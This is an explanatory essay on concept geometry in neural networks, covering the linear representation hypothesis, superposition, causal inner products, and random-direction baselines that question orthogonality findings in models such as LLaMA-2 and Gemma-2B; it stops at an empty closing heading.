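# Reading concept geometry in neural networks when concepts outnumber dimensions

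## Concepts as directions in a model's activations

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work inside. One branch, concept geometry, deals with how a network encodes properties of its input, such as a text being in French or an image containing a dog, as directions in a space of numbers. Researchers commonly assign each property a direction and treat the angle between two directions as evidence about how the two properties relate. They usually take a right angle as a sign that the properties are unrelated. But a space of n dimensions holds at most n directions at right angles to one another, and the text that a language model handles has far more properties than that.

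### Activation vectors and angles

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of n numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In large models, n is several thousand. The geometry is the same with n = 2, where an activation vector such as (3, 4) is a point in the plane, or the arrow from the origin to that point.

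The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Because (1, 0) has length 1, this number is also the projection of (3, 4) onto (1, 0), which is how far (3, 4) extends in that direction. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing a dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Here it is 3/5 = 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite direction and 0 a right angle. Vectors at a right angle are called orthogonal. For example, (1, 2) and (2, −1) are orthogonal because their dot product is 2 − 2 = 0.

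### The additive model

A concept, or feature, is a property of the input whose value the activations may carry. Write z_i for the value of concept i: 1 or 0 for a property that is simply present or absent, or a number in between for a matter of degree. In the framework of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, these values depend on the text alone, so a concept exists whether or not any model encodes it. The additive model gives each of N concepts a vector a_i, its representation direction, and adds these vectors up in proportion to the values:

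h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_N a_N

Suppose "is in French" has the direction (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" has the direction (0, 1). If a French text that mentions a dog in passing has values of 1 and 0.5 for these concepts, it produces the activation (1, 0.5). Only this last step, from values to activations, is linear. Working out that a text is in French can take any amount of nonlinear computation, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the study of small networks that made this picture popular.

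The idea is older than large language models. Earlier systems represented single words as vectors, called word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Such arithmetic works inconsistently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one set of these analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

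### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the activations of trained models approximately follow the additive model. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The term's meaning varies between papers.

The weak and strong forms of the claim differ first in how many concepts they cover. In the weak form, "some or many" of the features that a network uses have directions (Smith, 2024, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*). In the strong form, all or the vast majority do. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding many directions reveals little about whatever has no direction. A chess program, for example, might move its knights correctly using a mix of heuristics, with no direction for the rule about knights. Smith suspects that much research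 nonetheless relies on the strong form without stating it, for instance when researchers try to list all of a model's features and check each one for safety.

Taken literally, the strong form has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. How much this matters depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features add and scale, which the original statement had combined. Olah thinks the second claim matters much more, because most methods would need only modest changes if some features are circles, but researchers would have to start over if features do not add.

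No counterexample can refute the weak form, because a concept without a direction can always be counted among those it never covered. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of concept alone can decide the result. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces on the same boards reached 99%.

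The papers also differ on what it takes to count as linear. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three senses:

- *Subspace.* The differences woman − man, queen − king and so on all lie along one line, and this line represents the concept male/female.
- *Measurement.* A linear probe, which is a vector b_i whose dot product with the activation estimates the concept's value, can tell whether the output will be in French.
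- *Intervention.* Adding a fixed vector to the activation, a practice called steering, switches the output from English to French and changes nothing else.

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of n numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that they are different kinds of object, and that success with one does not by itself support a claim about the other.

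None of the three senses involves angles. Researchers introduce angles when they gather evidence by comparing directions by their cosines, and Yao and colleagues stress that this step needs an extra assumption about how to measure angles in the space. For example, changing the coordinates so that every point (x, y) moves to (x + y, y) turns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which reduces the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees. If the weights applied to this layer undo the change, the model still gives exactly the same output for every input. For word embeddings, which have no preferred coordinates, the model's behavior gives no reason to choose 90 degrees over 45.

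### Four inferences in the clean geometric reading

In practice researchers often go from "this concept has a direction" to a good deal more. Four inferences are involved, and a convenient name for the whole package is the clean geometric reading:

1. Each concept has one direction, which serves for finding it, reading it and changing it.
2. The projection of an activation on that direction gives the amount of the concept.
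3. Right angles between directions mean that the concepts are independent.
4. Moving the activation along one direction leaves the other concepts alone.

Two concepts on orthogonal axes can be read and changed separately. Suppose again that French is (1, 0) and dog is (0, 1). The activation (1, 0.5) has projections 1 and 0.5, which are the true values. Adding (1, 0) to it gives (2, 0.5), which raises the French reading by 1 and leaves the dog reading unchanged. The two readings are also statistically independent if dogs turn up equally often in French texts and in other texts. Orthogonal axes don't guarantee this, because it depends on the texts. The directions could still be orthogonal if every French text in the collection mentioned a dog.

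If we add a third concept, "is a question", to the same plane, its direction can't be at right angles to both axes, so it must overlap with at least one of them. Suppose its direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An English question that doesn't mention a dog then produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). Projecting this activation onto the axes gives 0.6 for French and 0.8 for dog, although both true values are 0. The unwanted part of a reading that comes from other active concepts is called interference.

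Steering has the same problem. Adding the question direction raises the French reading by 0.6 and the dog reading by 0.8, and adding the French direction raises the question reading by 0.6.

Orthogonal directions in this plane also no longer ensure independent readings. The French and dog directions are still orthogonal, but every question now raises both readings. If the three concepts vary independently and by equal amounts, the French and dog readings have a correlation of about 0.32, although the concepts themselves are uncorrelated. An angle smaller than 90 degrees does not indicate related concepts either, since question and French are independent concepts whose directions are not orthogonal.

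The idea of one direction per concept only partly holds. Each concept still has a vector that the model adds when the concept is present, but no vector reads it without interference from the others. To read "question" without interference, a probe would need a dot product of 0 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the only such vector in the plane is (0, 0), which reads nothing. This interference comes from having a third concept in the plane, not from overlap alone. Garg and colleagues show with "cat" and "happy" that two concepts in a plane can be read exactly even when their representation directions overlap, provided the readout directions differ from them.

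### Superposition

The three values can still be recovered if each is exactly 0 or 1. With the directions above, the eight possible combinations land on eight different points, so a lookup table would recover all three values perfectly, though no set of projections can. If the values can be anything between 0 and 1, the lookup table fails too, because a pure question and a text with 0.6 of French and 0.8 of dog produce the same activation.

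Whether directions overlap and whether values are recoverable are thus separate matters, and the definition of superposition by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, has a clause for each. A set of concepts is in superposition when:

- *Overlap:* the direction of every concept in the set has a non-zero dot product with the direction of at least one other.
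- *Recoverability:* there is a single decoder, meaning a procedure that takes h and estimates the values, whose estimate of every concept in the set is accurate to within a chosen tolerance.

Prieto and colleagues measure accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the concept's value. It equals 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. Elhage and colleagues had used "superposition" more loosely, for any representation with more features than dimensions. The stricter definition also requires that a decoder can recover the concepts, so it excludes three concepts in a plane if no decoder can recover them. It does not require more concepts than dimensions, so two overlapping concepts in a thousand-dimensional space qualify if a decoder can recover them.

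The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which decoding accuracy depends on how many concepts are active. Three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When one concept is active with value 1, the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU operation) returns 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When two concepts are active with value 1, the same decoder returns 0.5 for each, half the true value. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). An input with none of the three concepts gives the same activation, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

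Recovery is good on average over many inputs only if the concepts seldom occur together. This condition is usually called sparsity, meaning that only k of the N concepts are active on any one input, where k is a small fraction of N. Most arguments that models can hold more concepts than dimensions rely on sparsity.

### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation vector. Researchers noticed long ago that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Superposition would explain this, since a layer with more concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, because rotating orthogonal concept directions away from the neuron axes can make a single neuron respond to several concepts.

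If French lies at (1, 0) and dog at (0, 1), each concept has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves French to (0.71, 0.71) and dog to (−0.71, 0.71). French texts and texts about dogs now each change both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and projecting onto the rotated directions still returns the true values with no interference. As Shi and colleagues note, this arrangement fails the overlap clause, so it is not superposition.

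How much the coordinate axes matter depends on the layer. Where the network applies an activation function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately, the axes are special, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, has no special axes. In layers that do, mixed neurons may be less of an obstacle than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the MLP layers of language models, which apply such a function, are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Researchers had turned to these autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set, largely because single neurons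 seemed too hard to interpret.

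## Theorems that give independent concepts orthogonal directions

The theorems usually cited to connect orthogonality with independence show that, under certain conditions on the model, concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions. One of these conditions is always that the space has enough dimensions. The theorems do not show the converse, that orthogonal directions mean the concepts are independent, as in the simple geometric reading.

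### Concepts defined by pairs of words

In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of the final activation h with a stored vector u(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h · u(y)), so the log odds of "queen" over "king" are h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

Park and colleagues build their definitions on this fact. They specify a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, so king/queen and man/woman specify male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values has an output. For example, male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be in French and Russian at once.

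If the differences for all of a concept's word pairs point the same way, that shared direction is the readout direction b_i, which Park and colleagues call the unembedding representation. A probe trained on text might use gender to predict language if French texts were mostly about men. The direction b_i avoids this problem because it comes only from word pairs.

The representation direction a_i, which they call the embedding representation, is for steering. Adding it to h must raise the odds of concept i and leave the odds of every separable concept as they were. Since log-odds are dot products, this comes to two conditions:

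a_i · b_i > 0, and a_i · b_j = 0 for every concept j separable from i.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words in a plane, with king at (0, 0), queen at (1, 0), roi at (1, 1) and reine at (2, 1). The readout direction for "female" is (1, 0) and the one for "French" is (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the log-odds of queen over king by 1, but it does the same for roi over king. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of queen over king by 1 and leaves those of roi over king unchanged, so (1, −1) is the representation direction for "female". The one for "French" is (0, 1).

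### The causal inner product

An inner product assigns a number to each pair of vectors, which determines lengths and angles. Every inner product on n-dimensional space has the form vᵀMw, where M is a symmetric matrix such that vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero v. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix.

The model's behavior doesn't determine M, so Park and colleagues choose it by its effect on concepts. They define a causal inner product as any inner product with b_iᵀMb_j = 0 for every pair of separable concepts. In the four-word example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) satisfies this condition. It sends (1, 1) to (0, 1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 0.

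The same matrix M turned each readout direction into the matching representation direction. Their unification theorem shows that this happens for a concept i whenever there are n − 1 other concepts, each separable from i, whose readout directions form a basis of the space together with b_i. Mb_i has a positive dot product with b_i and a zero dot product with the b_j of every concept j separable from i, which are the two conditions on a_i. The basis assumption ensures that only one direction meets both conditions. In coordinates where M becomes the identity, the same vector can be used to read a concept and to steer it.

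The orthogonality of separable concepts is part of the definition here, so the theorem proves only what follows if some inner product makes them orthogonal. It doesn't prove that they are orthogonal in a trained model, and a given model might not have such an inner product.

To find M without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues add a statistical assumption. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its scores a_i · u and a_j · u should be uncorrelated whenever i and j are separable. This determines M up to n scale factors, for which they have no principled choice. Setting them all to 1 gives

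M = Cov(u)⁻¹,

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The corresponding change of coordinates is called whitening, and it makes the word vectors vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between coordinates. For the four words above, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse is 4 times the matrix we found by hand, which gives the same angles.

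The formula depends on the mix of words in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had twice as many English male and French female words as English female and French male words, whitening would put "female" and "French" about 109 degrees apart, although the two concepts would be as separable as before.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and four pairs of languages, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each concept.

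They first checked whether word pairs for the same concept share a direction by comparing each pair's difference with the average of the others. For 26 concepts, the differences lined up much better than those of random word pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as bus/seats.

They then computed the causal inner product for every pair of concepts. Most values were near zero, and the larger ones clustered among related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalization also overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish capitalize by similar rules.

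The ordinary dot product did fairly well on LLaMA-2 too, though it gave frequent⇒infrequent a large overlap with many concepts separable from it. On Google's smaller Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still worked. So how much a right angle in raw coordinates means may depend on the model.

The steering experiment used 15 prompts, such as "Long live the", for which the model predicts "king". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king". When the vector was added at the largest strength, "queen" became the top word for "Long live the" and "king" dropped out of the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen" second.

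I think these results are good evidence that single-word contrasts have directions at the output, and that one can often steer with them separately. They are weaker evidence about what a right angle means, for two reasons. Lee and colleagues report that later controls with random concepts weakened the orthogonality finding. The experiment also used only 27 concepts in a 4,096-dimensional space, so it doesn't test the theory when dimensions are scarce.

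The converse inference, from orthogonality to separability, also fails in this data. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish are nearly orthogonal, but they aren't separable by the definition, because no output can be in English and German at once. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which compares concepts across languages, still treats a causal inner product near zero as a sign of approximate separability.

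The definition of a concept is also narrow. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no word pair captures truthfulness, since no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even king/queen is ambiguous, because the two words also differ in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead compute a concept's direction from the activations of contrasting prompts. This covers many more concepts, but the definition no longer requires separability, so the argument for right angles no longer applies.

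### Why training might produce right angles

The ordinary dot product partly works on LLaMA-2, even though the training objective doesn't favor one set of coordinates over another. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) look for an explanation in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors.

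One simplified model of text has N yes/no concepts, and each of the 2^N combinations has its own word. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. The concepts may depend on one another, and a graph shows the direct dependencies. The network learns one vector for each context and one for each word.

Part of the model's task is to learn that some words are impossible in some contexts, such as female words after a context that fixes "male". Softmax probabilities never reach zero, so the loss keeps shrinking as the vectors grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this part of the task turns all the word differences for a concept toward a single direction. If the vectors start out orthogonal and the context vectors are also trained, the difference between contexts turns toward that same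 direction, so a_i and b_i become parallel.

Orthogonality follows if the network also learns the correct probabilities. Suppose two concepts take the values (1, 1) and (0, 0) with probability 0.4 each, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) with probability 0.1 each. With no context, the odds of the word for (1, 1) over the word for (0, 1) are 0.4/0.1 = 4. In a context that fixes the second concept at 1, the two probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, so the odds are still 4. The two context vectors must therefore have the same dot product with the difference between the two word vectors. That difference is the direction of the first concept, so it is orthogonal to the difference between the context vectors, which is the change that fixes the second concept. Once a_i and b_i are parallel, the two concept directions are also orthogonal.

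Jiang and colleagues state this theorem for concepts that the graph separates, but the argument also works for the two concepts in the example, which have a correlation of 0.6. Fixing a concept rescales the probabilities of all the words that remain possible by the same factor, which cancels in the odds. So the right angles in this model don't distinguish independent concepts from dependent ones. In the simulations, too, the learned directions were nearly orthogonal whatever the dependencies in the graph, as long as there were enough dimensions.

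Real models would struggle to meet the assumption that every combination of concepts has its own word, since LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens could cover all the combinations of only 14 concepts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real models may violate it, and that a_i and b_i may not match perfectly. They checked the match on LLaMA-2 with pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as a table being "too wide" or "too narrow" for a doorway. The average cosine between the change in activation and the matching word difference was 0.042, against 0.011 for unrelated pairs, so the difference is in the predicted direction but both values are tiny.

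### Hierarchies and categories

Many concepts have no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". "Animal" is one example, and it also contains other concepts, such as "mammal" and "bird". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such cases. It uses whitened coordinates and identifies each concept with the set of words that have the corresponding property.

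They define a concept's vector more strictly than before. Adding the vector for "animal" must raise the probability of animal words without changing the relative odds of mammals and birds, or of "cat" and "dog". Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the vector, and, with a suitable choice of origin, all non-animal words have a dot product of 0. This shared value gives the vector a length, which makes it meaningful to subtract one concept's vector from another's.

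The main theorem is that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal". The difference vector shifts probability from other animals to mammals. Adding the animal vector must not affect this choice among animals, so the dot product of the two vectors has to be 0.

For example, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). Mammal minus animal, (0, 1, 0), and bird minus mammal, (0, -1, 1), are both orthogonal to "animal". But "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, because both contain the animal vector. This overlap matters for sparse autoencoders, which are usually used to find separate features for animal, mammal and bird. Park and colleagues warn that such features could be hard to disentangle, and suggest looking for the differences instead.

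A second result concerns mutually exclusive categories. If a model can give mammal, bird and fish any mix of probabilities, their three vectors must form a triangle. If the vectors lay on one line, the model couldn't make "fish" more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird. Four categories form a tetrahedron, and m categories form a simplex, which generalizes these shapes and takes up m − 1 dimensions.

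The tests used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and covered 593 noun and 364 verb categories in Gemma-2B. Each category's vector was estimated from 70% of its words. The other 30% scored close to the predicted value on that vector, and random words scored close to 0. The cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent vectors were also close to 0. Results on LLaMA-3-8B were similar. Without whitening, the right angles in Gemma disappeared. Lee and colleagues report that random-concept controls weakened this orthogonality result too.

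The steering results show that the separation holds on average but not for every pair of words. Adding the plant⇒animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. Across individual word pairs, though, the reptile–mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.22. An increase of that size multiplies the odds between two words by more than 3.

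### Compositional generalization in vision models

The results above all concern the final layer of language models. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) instead derives orthogonality from the ability to recognize familiar concepts in new combinations. For example, a model that has seen many cats sitting on people should still recognize both in a picture of a person on a cat.

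In their setting, a fixed encoder turns each image into an activation vector, and one linear probe per concept learns from images that cover only some combinations. With N yes/no concepts, the theorem allows two kinds of training set. One is any set of 2^(N−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other has N + 1 combinations: a starting point, plus one variation for each concept. The theorem then makes three demands:

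- The readout has a region of the space for every combination of values.
- Probes trained on any allowed set classify all combinations correctly.
- Probes trained on different allowed sets assign the same probabilities.

Under these conditions, each activation is a sum of one vector per concept, and the vectors that switch different concepts from 0 to 1 are orthogonal. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent drives a linear classifier toward the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Because the probes must agree across training sets, every activation must lie exactly on the margin. The shortest line between the classes then joins two images that differ in a single concept, so switching that concept always adds the same vector, which is parallel to its probe. Switching any other concept can't change the probe's output, so that concept's vector is orthogonal to the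 probe.

The four points from the word example show how a probe can misclassify an unseen combination when the size and color directions are 45 degrees apart. Let (0, 0) be a small blue shape, (1, 0) a large blue one, (1, 1) a small red one and (2, 1) a large red one. If a size probe is trained on every shape but the small red one, its widest-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so it classifies the small red shape as large.

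However, the direction (1, −1) is a correct probe for size, since it gives 0 for both small shapes and 1 for both large ones. So the encoder has kept size and color linearly readable, but the training procedure does not find the right probe. I therefore read "requires" in the title as "requires, if the probes come from standard training and must be equally good whichever allowed set they learned from". Uselis and colleagues call the demand for identical probabilities an idealization. They also prove the converse, that sums of orthogonal concept vectors are enough for such probes to generalize.

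They then measured how close real encoders come, using the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on sets of images with systematically varied attributes. Sums of concept vectors explained about 40–60% of the variance in the activations, against 12–42% for a random baseline. The average similarity between the directions of different concepts was about 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Across models, a better fit to the additive form correlated with higher accuracy on unseen combinations, but a better encoder might improve both without one causing the other. The number of concepts was again small, for example six in one image set.

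### The dimension limit

The four results rest on different assumptions, but each needs room for its right angles.

| Result | Where it applies | What counts as a concept | What must combine freely | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inner product | Final layer of a language model | A contrast between paired words | The values of any two separable concepts | At least as many as pairwise separable concepts |
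| Right angles from training | Final layer, in a simplified model of text | A yes/no property of the next word | All N concepts at once | At least N |
| Hierarchies and categories | Final layer of a language model | A set of words | For simplices, the probabilities of the categories | One per level of a hierarchy; m − 1 for m categories |
| Compositional generalization | Image activations read by linear probes | A yes/no attribute of an image | All N attributes at once | At least N |

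Park and colleagues don't say how many concepts can have mutually orthogonal directions under a causal inner product, but their definition implies a limit. Suppose v_1, …, v_m are nonzero vectors that are mutually orthogonal under some inner product, and that c_1 v_1 + … + c_m v_m = 0. Taking the inner product of both sides with any v_j leaves c_j⟨v_j, v_j⟩ = 0, because the other terms vanish. Since ⟨v_j, v_j⟩ is positive, c_j = 0. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, so an n-dimensional space can contain at most n of them.

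The argument works for any M. Whitening can change which directions are orthogonal, but it can't increase the number of directions that are mutually orthogonal. If a model has more than n pairwise separable concepts, it has no causal inner product. For LLaMA-2, the limit is 4,096 such concepts.

The separability conditions can be impossible to satisfy for a single concept i, even if the other concepts aren't separable from one another. Suppose the readout directions of the concepts separable from i span the whole space. The representation direction a_i must have a dot product of 0 with each of these directions. Since a_i is a linear combination of them, its dot product with itself is also 0. So a_i is the zero vector, which contradicts the condition a_i · b_i > 0. Therefore, no vector can steer concept i without affecting at least one of the others.

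The unification theorem needs n − 1 concepts separable from i to determine a_i. The readout directions of any other concepts separable from i must lie in the span of the readout directions of those n − 1. If any of them lies outside that span, no a_i exists.

Real models may not exceed the limit for contrasts between single words, because the vocabulary must contain the four words that make a pair of concepts separable. But researchers also look inside models for concepts such as topics, tones and facts about whole passages, and I expect these to outnumber the dimensions easily.

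Uselis and colleagues prove that if linear probes classify every combination of N concepts correctly, the representation must have at least N dimensions, however the probes were trained. This bound doesn't involve angles or depend on how many values each concept has, whereas a simplex of m categories needs m − 1 dimensions. The simplex requirement is stricter because the model must be able to set the categories' probabilities freely, not just rank the right category first.

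Suppose every readout direction has length 1 under M, but the inner product of any two can lie anywhere between −ε and ε instead of being exactly 0. More than n directions can satisfy this if ε isn't too small. Steering still works approximately, because adding c · Mb_i raises the log-odds of concept i by c and changes those of any other concept by at most cε. With c = 5 and ε = 0.1, another concept's log-odds change by at most 0.5, so its odds rise or fall by a factor of at most about 1.65.

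Reading is more fragile because the errors from all active concepts add up. In whitened coordinates, where each concept has the same vector for reading and steering, k − 1 other concepts at full value can shift a reading by up to (k − 1)ε. With ε = 0.1, ten other concepts could make an absent concept look fully present.

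## Near-orthogonality that arises by chance

Two directions picked at random in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The small cosines that Park and colleagues measured in Gemma-2B might therefore reflect the size of the space and have little to do with the concepts. Checking this requires a chance baseline, which is the set of cosines that the same procedure gives for meaningless concepts.

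### Random directions

If two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions are equally likely to point in any direction, the cosine between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Rotating the coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis doesn't change the angle between them, so the cosine equals the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the second vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average by symmetry, so each averages 1/n, which makes the standard deviation 1/√n.

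The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.71 in a plane, where random directions are often nearly parallel. The standard deviation falls to 0.1 in 100 dimensions and to 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. About 95% of random pairs in Gemma-2B's space have cosines between −0.043 and 0.043, which puts them within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

Larger cosines are more likely to appear among many pairs. A thousand random vectors form 499,500 pairs. In 2,048 dimensions, the probability that a given pair has a cosine beyond 0.1 in either direction is about 6 in a million, so about three of the pairs do. The largest overlap is only a little above 0.1, or about 6 degrees from a right angle. A set of 1,000 concept directions whose largest overlap is this size is therefore no closer to orthogonal than random vectors would be.

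The heatmap of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 has the same problem on a smaller scale. It contains 351 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, where the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016 and the largest of 351 would be about 0.05. Park and colleagues compared word pairs with random pairs in that study, but they did not compare the angles between concepts with those between random concepts. Random directions would also produce near-zero entries, so those entries are uninformative, but the large values among related concepts are well outside what chance would give.

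### Emotions, nonsense and untrained word vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the hierarchy paper's code, with its original settings, on material that should not show the predicted geometry. The hierarchy paper's figures had shown animal words in the plane of two concept vectors, such as "animal" and "mammal", and animal categories at the corners of a simplex.

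For the first control, ChatGPT supplied lists of words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Because joy and sadness are opposites, Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to have negative scores on the sadness vector. Instead, the joy words clustered around zero, as if the two emotions were unrelated.

The second control used five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories had the same right angles as the animals and also formed a simplex.

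In the third control, Golechha and colleagues kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's trained word vectors with random ones. The right angles and simplices appeared again, so training isn't needed to produce them. The researchers concluded that the original results are "trivially true" in high dimensions.

A list of random words passes the test for a real category if researchers use the same words to estimate the category's vector and to test it. The method that Park and colleagues use estimates this vector as roughly the average of the category's word vectors. In whitened coordinates, a word vector has a squared length of about n, so the average of 100 random word vectors has a squared length of about n/100. Each of the 100 words also has a dot product of about n/100 with the average, because its vector makes up a hundredth of it. Dividing this dot product by the average's squared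 length gives a score of about 1 for each word on the list, while any other word scores about 0. With n = 2,048, the scatter around both values is only about 0.22. The theory predicts the same scores for a real category, with 1 for members and 0 for everything else.

The emotion result is less damaging to the theory than it looks. "Bliss" is no more a sadness word than "table" is, so joy words should also score 0 under the theory. But readers can't tell an opposite from an unrelated concept in the plot, and Golechha and colleagues object that such a representation is little use for steering in both directions.

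### What whitening contributes

Golechha and colleagues explain the effect of whitening with a vocabulary of six tokens, the letters a to f, in a space of at least six dimensions. Whitening can make their vectors exactly orthogonal, regardless of where training put them. We can then invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

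With the six word vectors as axes, the vector for "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Lant minus blegg is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. This is the right angle that the hierarchy theorem predicts between "animal" and "mammal minus animal". The same right angle would appear if the bleggs were a, d and f, so it carries no information about the model.

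Whitening fixes how much Gemma's word vectors overlap on average, although it cannot make them all orthogonal, because there are 256,000 tokens in only 2,048 dimensions. After whitening, the words' scores along any given direction have a variance of 1, so a word vector with n coordinates has an average squared length of n. If the words have similar lengths, their cosines with that direction are typically about 1/√n, the same as for random vectors. This is true of any word vectors, trained or not, so training can still determine which words overlap but has almost no influence on the average amount after whitening.

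Before whitening, the average overlap can be much larger. Suppose every vector has half of its squared length along one shared axis, pointing either way at random. Any two vectors then have a cosine close to 0.5 or −0.5, even in 2,048 dimensions. Whitening shrinks the shared axis to the same scale as the others, and the typical cosine falls to 0.022. So 1/√n is a poor baseline for raw activations, and researchers need to use random concepts to measure chance overlaps there.

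### Why random categories form simplices

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For three points it is a triangle, unless the points lie on a line. Categories form a simplex if none of their vectors lies in the flat space through the others, which implies that none lies in the convex hull of the others.

In a plane, a fourth random point can easily land inside the triangle formed by the first three. In 2,048 dimensions that triangle has no volume, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it. Five random category vectors therefore form a four-dimensional simplex, as the nonsense categories did. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi showing that the number of random points must be enormous before one is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the rest.

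A simplex would be more informative if the words of each category gathered at its corner. Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied to the critics that the theory predicts this, and that real words scatter somewhat around the corners. But words used to estimate a category's corner gather there even when the category is nonsense, because the estimate relies on their average. This test therefore needs words that were not used in the estimate.

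### The authors' reply and the new baselines

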